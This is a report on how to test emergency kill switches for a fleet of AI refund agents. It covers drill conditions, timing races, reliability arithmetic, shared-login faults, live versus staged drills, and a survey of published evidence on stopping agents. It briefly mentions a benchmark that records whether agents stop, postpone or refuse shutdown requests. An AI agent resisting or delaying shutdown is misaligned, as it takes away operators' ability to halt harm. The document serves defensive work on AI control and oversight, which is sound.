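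*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* gives an example of such a gap. When its author interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but the command still finished and took effect in all three runs.

The switch and the payments service have separate clocks, and a difference of a few seconds could make a failed test look like a pass. To avoid this, the drill software can send the payments service a labelled lookup when the switch is pressed, so that the service's own log also marks the press. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* similarly recommends counting requests by sequence number, because a test based on timestamps can mistake a request made in the same millisecond as the stop for one made after it.

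The team has to keep watching after the refunds stop. Twenty-four hours is long enough for the 15-minute tokens to expire and the 02:00 retry job to run.

A drill can also pass because there was nothing to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark of external kill switches for web agents, corrects for agents that refuse a harmful task before they encounter the switch. If 60 of 100 agents refuse on their own and the switch halts 30 of the other 40, its success rate is 75 per cent, not 30 per cent. The retailer should count a drill only if refunds were going through and all six kinds of work were under way just before someone pressed the switch.

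The benchmark also tests each switch on 250 harmless tasks, because a switch that halted every agent would otherwise get a perfect score. Supplier payments at the retailer should continue throughout the drill.

Finally, the team should check that the drill can detect a failure, for example by deliberately leaving one test agent with a direct credential for the payments service. If the drill still passes, it does not cover that access route.

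### Repeating the drill when something is broken

| Condition | How the team creates it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Status service offline | Cut it off from all three gateways two seconds before the press | Refunds stop within 70 seconds, as the leases run out |
| One gateway isolated | Cut off only that gateway before the press | The other two refuse refunds promptly, and the third does so within 70 seconds |
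| Restart | Restart the status database, the gateways and the agents' servers while the fleet is suspended | No refund goes out until two managers approve a restart |
| Usual login unavailable | Disable the company's login system before the press | An employee can still stop the fleet within 70 seconds |

If engineers cut off the status service two minutes early in the offline test, the leases will expire and refunds will stop before anyone presses the switch. The drill would then test an outage, not an emergency stop during one.

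The team should also press the switch at different points in an agent's work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists several, including before a request goes out, halfway through a reply, while a tool is running and during the wait before a retry. It recommends repeating the test 30 times at points where the result may depend on which of two events happens first, such as a stop and an approval. One of the author's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and the author found no cause.

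### What 30 clean drills prove

An intermittent fault can go undetected through many tests. If a switch fails at random in one press out of ten, the chance of 30 successes in a row is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2 per cent.

More generally, if a switch has failure rate *p*, the chance of *n* independent successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

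*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean drills | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

After 30 drills without a failure, the retailer can claim only that the switch fails less than about one time in ten. To claim a failure rate below one in a hundred, it would need almost 25 years of monthly drills without a failure. Khan uses the same arithmetic when measuring how often models request risky combinations of actions. A combination that occurs in 3 per cent of runs has a 4.8 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs, so Khan gives a margin of error even when the count is zero.

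A failed drill has to stay in the count. One failure in 30 drills is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent. If engineers then repair the fault, they need a new series of drills to test the repaired switch.

The drills must also be independent. Thirty drills in one afternoon share the same software, credentials and network. They may reveal a random timing fault, but they won't reveal that the switch's credential expires next month.

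### The probability of failure on demand

An expired credential could leave the switch broken for months before anyone needs it. Engineers who design industrial shutdown systems measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the average probability that a safety function won't work if needed. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* quotes the definition from the reliability specialist Rausand, who equates it with the average share of time the function is unavailable. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, prefer this measure for safety functions that are rarely needed, which describes a kill switch well.

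Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, every drill finds any fault present, and staff repair it immediately. If the drills are T apart, a fault begins on average halfway between two of them and stays hidden for T/2. The share of time for which the switch is broken is therefore about:

PFD ≈ λT/2

Assuming 0.5 faults a year, the chance that the switch is broken when needed is 25 per cent with yearly drills (0.5 × 1/2) and about 2 per cent with monthly drills (0.5 × (1/12)/2). The formula slightly overstates the risk when drills are far apart, because a broken switch can't break again. The exact figure for yearly drills is 21 per cent.

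For comparison, process plants grade their safety functions by this probability, and the lowest of the four grades requires it to be below 10 per cent. If the retailer tested its kill switch once a year, the switch would not meet the requirement for the lowest grade.

The fault rate is the least certain part of the calculation. The retailer can estimate it from its own drills, but one fault found in two years is consistent with a wide range of rates. Comparing intervals is more reliable, because halving the time between drills roughly halves the risk whatever the fault rate is.

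### Two switches that share a login

The retailer could have a second switch that blocks the fleet directly at the payments service. If each switch has a 2.1 per cent chance of being broken and staff test both on the same day, a formula from the automation company Yokogawa (λ²T²/3) gives a chance of about 0.06 per cent that both are broken, assuming they fail independently. Multiplying the two chances gives about 0.04 per cent, which is too low because both switches are most likely to be broken just before the next drill.

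The switches are not independent if they share a login system, a network or an administrator who makes the same mistake twice. Yokogawa's formula represents such shared faults with β, the share of faults that affect both switches. If every drill finds all faults, it becomes:

PFD ≈ (1 − β)² × λ²T²/3 + β × λT/2

With monthly drills and 10 per cent of faults shared between the two switches (β), the chance that neither works when needed is about 0.26 per cent, more than four times the figure for independent switches. Shared faults account for about four-fifths of that chance. If all faults were shared, it would be 2.1 per cent, the same as with one switch.

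To find out whether two kill switches depend on the same login, the team has to disable the login and then try both switches. Testing each switch on an ordinary day won't reveal the dependence, because the login will be working. It also helps to schedule the monthly tests of the two switches two weeks apart, so that a fault that disables both shows up within two weeks instead of a month.

### Changes that make old results unreliable

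A developer can break a kill switch without changing the switch itself. Khan's cancellation tests suggest that if a developer rewrote a refund tool to run on a worker thread, cancelling the run might no longer stop a refund.

Tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that could run in two ways. In one of them, 32 recordings of expected behaviour and six test files were failing while the default tests passed. Some of the recordings may have been out of date, but nobody could know that without running them.

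Lu therefore calls for new checks whenever the relevant configuration changes. For the refund fleet, this would include changes to the agent software, model, tools, credentials and connection to the payments service. If one of these changes every two weeks, 30 successful monthly drills will have tested about 30 different systems.

Automated drills on a test copy make this manageable. Thirty 15-minute drills take seven and a half hours, so the retailer could run them overnight before installing an update. Lu also hopes teams can reuse earlier evidence and check only what has changed, but says that deciding which findings remain valid is a research challenge.

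### Live drills and staged drills

A kill switch can be tested in a live drill, which stops the real fleet, or in a staged drill, which stops a test copy. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* describes the dilemma of full tests in industrial plants, where they can interrupt production and cost money, but without them nobody knows whether the safety function still works.

A ten-minute live drill at the retailer delays 300 refunds worth €12,000. It may also hold up the warehouse program that waits for each refund, or trigger a backup program that pays all the waiting refunds when the fleet stops responding. A live drill on a system that routes emergency calls would be reckless unless a substitute were already running.

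Staged drills avoid these dangers but miss some faults. A test copy usually has its own credentials, fewer servers and a simulated payments service, so it won't reveal an expired credential in the real system or a forgotten connection to the real payments service. A test's coverage is the share of faults it can find. *Safety*, an article on industrial shutdown systems, warns that people often misunderstand or overlook coverage and then make overly optimistic claims.

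Yokogawa's formula for a single switch includes coverage, C:

PFD ≈ C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λL/2

Here L is how long a fault that the regular test misses can stay hidden. The table uses the same assumed rate of 0.5 faults a year, and is based on the assumption that a staged drill finds 80 per cent of them and a live drill finds all.

| Drills | Probability that the switch is broken |
|---|---|
| One live drill a year | 25% |
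| Monthly staged drills and no live drill for three years | 16.7% |
| Six live drills a year | 4.2% |
| Monthly staged drills and two live drills a year | 4.2% |
| Monthly live drills | 2.1% |

Staged drills alone leave a large risk because the faults they miss accumulate. Staged drills combined with two live drills a year do as well as six live drills.

The number of live drills worth running depends on the loss if the switch fails. Suppose the retailer has one real emergency a year, a broken switch adds an hour's refunds (€72,000) to the loss, and each live drill costs €600 in complaints and extra work. If the retailer runs only live drills, going from one a year to six costs €3,000 more and reduces the expected loss by €15,000. Going from six to twelve costs another €3,600 but reduces the expected loss by only another €1,500. An operator whose agents could harm people or other companies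 should drill more often, because the possible loss is much larger.

The retailer can limit the disruption by starting with the pilot fleet of 50 agents. Industrial plants similarly move emergency shutdown valves part of the way to check that they aren't stuck, without halting the flow. Suspending the pilot fleet tests the real credentials and network, but it doesn't show that the switch can reach the other 950 agents. The retailer therefore still has to stop the whole fleet, just as plants still have to close their valves completely from time to time.

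### What public documents reveal

Public documents contain little evidence about whether operators can stop their agents and repair the damage. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about AI agents, including 46 research papers. Most of the rest were technical documents and governance frameworks. They looked for explicit evidence of several functions, including recovery, which they defined as a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an action's outside effects.

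| Function | Clearly present | Partly present | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |

Each of the last three rows leaves out one artifact because the function did not apply to it. Both clear cases of recovery came from research papers. Many other artifacts mentioned rollback or snapshots but didn't explain which effects the operator could reverse.

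Shi and DiFranzo warn against treating these figures, including the 3 per cent for recovery from mistakes, as estimates for AI systems in general, because companies may have controls that they don't disclose and many of the papers were about something else. The researchers also chose artifacts that described their systems in unusual detail, and one person did the main coding without an independent check. The review shows that readers can learn much more about what agents do than about how anyone would correct their mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well kill switches work.

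No AI company appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill on a deployed system or an outside audit of its kill switch. Some may run drills and keep the results private, since a detailed report could help attackers.

Published tests mostly measure something other than whether the switch works. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a shutdown request into a recorded conversation and notes whether the agent stops, postpones, refuses or asks to verify the request. This tests whether the agent cooperates, but a kill switch should work without the agent's cooperation.

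Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency, test staff and procedures at almost no risk to customers. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. According to SecurityWeek, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for an exercise on security incidents involving AI. Such an exercise might reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to stop the refund fleet at 03:00, but it can't detect an expired credential for the switch.

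California's order calls for continual independent verification, and outside verifiers will need more than a demonstration. At the retailer, they would need direct access to the payments service's records, a list of every route to the money and the freedom to choose when the drill takes place. Lu adds that neither the agents nor the shutdown software should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records, and that the verifier should report any questions it could not resolve. A successful check shows only that the switch works under the conditions it covered.

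A useful drill report for a customer choosing between suppliers would give the exact claim, the software versions, the payment records and every failed attempt. Tsipursky would also make the agents' permissions depend on the results. The operator could carefully give the agents more to do after a successful drill, but would have to repair the fault first if the drill failed.
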